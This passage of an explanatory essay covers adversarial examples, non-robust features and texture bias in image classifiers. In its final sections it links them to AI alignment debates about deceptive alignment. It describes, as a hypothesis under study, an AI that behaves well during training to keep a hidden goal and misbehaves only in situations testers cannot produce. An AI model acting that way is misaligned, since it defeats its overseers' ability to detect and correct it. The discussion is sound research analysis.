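3. They changed the pixels very slightly, in whatever direction made the ResNet-50 more confident that the picture showed a cat.
4. They stored the picture with the label "cat".

To a person, the result looks like a large collection of mislabelled photographs. In one version, the new labels were picked at random, so they had almost nothing to do with what people could see in the pictures. In the other, the labels followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned from the visible animals in that second version would get every dog in a normal test wrong.

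They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered test photographs with the correct labels. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
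| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |
| Guessing | 10 | 11 |

Networks trained only on images whose labels looked wrong still classified most of the nine-class test images correctly. The fixed-rule version is stronger evidence than the random one. In the random version, some visible features may have leaked into the altered pictures, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that such leakage can produce a small amount of accuracy. In the fixed-rule version, visible features point to the wrong class, so leakage can't easily explain a score four times chance.

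Different networks also seem to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often alterations made to fool the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

They write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature. By the two conditions, these patterns resemble texture. On ordinary photographs they satisfy the objective and produce correct names, and they defeat the purpose only when someone tampers with the picture. But they are much easier to tamper with. To mislead a network about an elephant's skin, someone has to visibly change the skin in the picture, whereas a change to these patterns can be too small to notice.

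Designers who care about tampering can write that into the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that an attacker could cause with a small change:

average of the maximum over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)

Adversarial training makes the brittle patterns useless to the network, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), a ResNet-50 scored 94.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures after standard training and 86.5% after adversarial training, so the brittle patterns had apparently contributed several points of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want robust and interpretable networks will have to build human assumptions into training explicitly.

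### Are these patterns real features?

Critics have not refuted the test accuracy results, but they disagree about what the networks learned. Some worry that the invisible patterns are artefacts of the dataset, like the metal tokens in the X-rays. Springer and colleagues proposed instead that many of the patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

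To test this, they trained networks on randomly relabelled pictures like those Ilyas and colleagues had made. They then tested the networks on pictures in which only the features of an adversarially trained network, which people can usually interpret, predicted the class. If the invisible patterns had been unrelated to the visible ones, the networks would have scored at chance. They scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on a nine-class ImageNet.

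In a stricter version with labels changed by a fixed rule, the scores were 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above guessing, and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The effect is small, but the visible features in this version point to the wrong answer, so even a score slightly above chance is some evidence of an effect. The result suggests that some of the invisible patterns are fragments of local shape or surface, which would make them less alien than they seem.

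Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only for networks trained on labels. An attacker can plant a meaningless mark in the training pictures of one class, and a network will learn to classify by the mark, so usefulness for classification doesn't prove much. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

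The researchers built one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels and with three methods that need no labels: SimCLR, which learns similar features for altered copies of the same picture, filling in masked patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary pictures.

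On a small, 200-class version of ImageNet, networks trained with labels kept 88% of their accuracy with only robust features and 65% with only non-robust ones. Networks trained to remove noise kept 86% and 14%. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR networks kept 79% and 43%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they work for one way of training and are close to useless for others.

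The drop is large, and the robust features, which also came from a network trained on labels, didn't show it. But the conclusion depends on a definition of "truly useful" that Ilyas and colleagues hadn't adopted. They claimed that the patterns predict labels on real photographs, and the 65% figure is consistent with that. Texture would probably pass the stricter test. Hermann and colleagues found that networks trained without labels also preferred texture, so it is useful for more than classification.

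Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on mislabelled pictures and again found that networks trained on them did much better than chance on ordinary test pictures. But they dispute that every adversarial example works this way, and divide them into those that change predictive patterns in the data and "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular network.

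To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an alteration changes a pattern that really predicts the class, the copies should have learned the pattern too, and their answers should change. If it exploits a quirk of one network, the copies should hardly react. The score for a picture is

distance between the copies' answers to the original and the altered picture / typical distance between their answers to two ordinary pictures from those classes

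A score near 1 means that the copies classify the altered picture as another class, and a score near 0 means a bug. As a check, the researchers applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial pictures still fooled the network about 95% of the time, but the network gave the true label about 86% of the time for pictures designed not to fool the copies.

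In networks with standard training, a sizeable share of the weakest attacks turned out to exploit bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues therefore seem to be right about many adversarial examples but not all of them, and they had said in a footnote that they did not claim to explain all of them. The distinction is useful for thinking about loopholes because a network that depends on a predictive pattern nobody noticed has met the training objective in an unexpected way, whereas a blind spot found in only one copy of the network is an ordinary defect that doesn't help it meet the objective.

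### The same example in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, use examples like the thneebs to argue about much more capable systems. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited talk by Evan Hubinger, describes a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, so either colour or shape would classify every training picture correctly. Hubinger says that when the network is then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped, it always goes by colour, because that rule is simpler and easier to find by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights.

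Hubinger uses the example as one step in a longer argument. A deceptively aligned system, in his sense, behaves well during training only to get through it with some other goal intact. A system that shares its developers' goals would behave the same way. He argues that if the two are indistinguishable in training, the training data can't determine which one the developers get, and the outcome depends on inductive bias, as it did with colour and shape.

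Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, thought the example had more to do with data than with which rule is easier to implement. Moving from colour to texture, he argued that networks rely on texture because the random crops used in training are so small that texture persists from one crop to the next but shape does not. He added that a network modelled on primate vision also preferred texture, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause, and that networks reliably learn shape when the crops leave more of the picture intact.

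In the crop experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks trained on centre crops leaned less towards texture but still preferred it, so the effect is in the direction this argument predicts but weaker than it claims. Turner's point about primate vision agrees with these results. The crop experiments don't test Hubinger's own example, which was about colour. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks shown uncropped pictures learned colour more easily than shape, as Hubinger would expect.

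Hubinger replied that neither data nor inductive bias matters more in any meaningful sense. If either one is fixed, varying the other can get a network to learn essentially any rule. He also denied that only artificial networks have the relevant biases, since any system that generalises well, including a brain, has to favour simple rules.

His first point is right in general. Asking whether data or inductive bias matters more is like asking whether a rectangle's area owes more to its width or its height. But the rectangle question has an answer when comparing two particular rectangles, and the question about data and inductive bias can have one when comparing two particular changes to training. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, different training pictures and longer training changed ResNet-50's shape bias far more than replacing its convolutions did. This helps someone decide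 what to change, even though it doesn't rank data and inductive bias in general.

The order in which a network learns may matter too. Hubinger distinguishes the possibility that similar training runs all reach the same simple solution from the possibility that the result depends on the path training takes. Lu and colleagues found that their stages of infant-like vision raised shape bias more in the natural order than in a random one, which fits the second possibility. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the related idea that how reliably a low-level cue predicts the label early in learning shapes how much the network later depends on it.

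### What texture can show about loophole-seeking

The texture case is good evidence for the general premise of Hubinger's argument. When several rules fit the training data, a network can learn one that its designers didn't expect, and a high score on similar test data won't reveal this. The rule that seems obvious to people is a poor guide to which one the network will learn.

Cotra's thneeb example, in which a network could identify objects by shape or by redness, is weak evidence about which rule a more capable system would learn. In the disagreement Cotra describes, pessimists think that truly wanting to help people is like the shape rule, a solution that training is unlikely to find. Optimists think that honesty is like redness, the rule that is easy to find. Both sides can use the example, but it can't settle their disagreement because it doesn't show which kind of goal is simpler.

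Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's post, disputed the simplicity argument. He pointed out that a deceptive system also needs an internal description of what the training rewards in order to do well in training. An aligned system could make that same description its goal, so the deceptive one needn't be any simpler. The elephant and cat example doesn't bear on whether a deceptive system would be simpler.

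The network also doesn't seek out the texture cue; training finds it. An ImageNet classifier has no description of the training objective and can't choose actions to exploit it. Training finds some loopholes in reinforcement learning in the same way, but a system that understands how people will score it and plans around that is doing something a classifier can't do.

Texture bias doesn't show that better learners find more loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. But texture was the easy solution, and the largest vision transformers have a much higher shape bias than ResNet-50. Those transformers also had far more training data, so their higher shape bias doesn't show that better learners find fewer loopholes.

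The biggest difference between texture bias and deceptive alignment is how easily people can separate the intended rule from the learned one. In his talk, Hubinger describes a program trained to reach a gold coin in the game CoinRun. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the program learned to go to the edge instead. Its designers can fix this by moving the coin, and Stylized-ImageNet does much the same for texture. A deceptively aligned system would notice the equivalent of a moved coin and go to it, because it understands what its trainers want.

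Another commenter asked why developers couldn't simply test such a system on data unlike its training data. Hubinger answered that the system might misbehave only in situations the developers can't generate, since recognising a situation can be easier than producing one. Testing for texture bias doesn't face this obstacle, because anyone with a style-transfer program can make an image of a cat with elephant skin.
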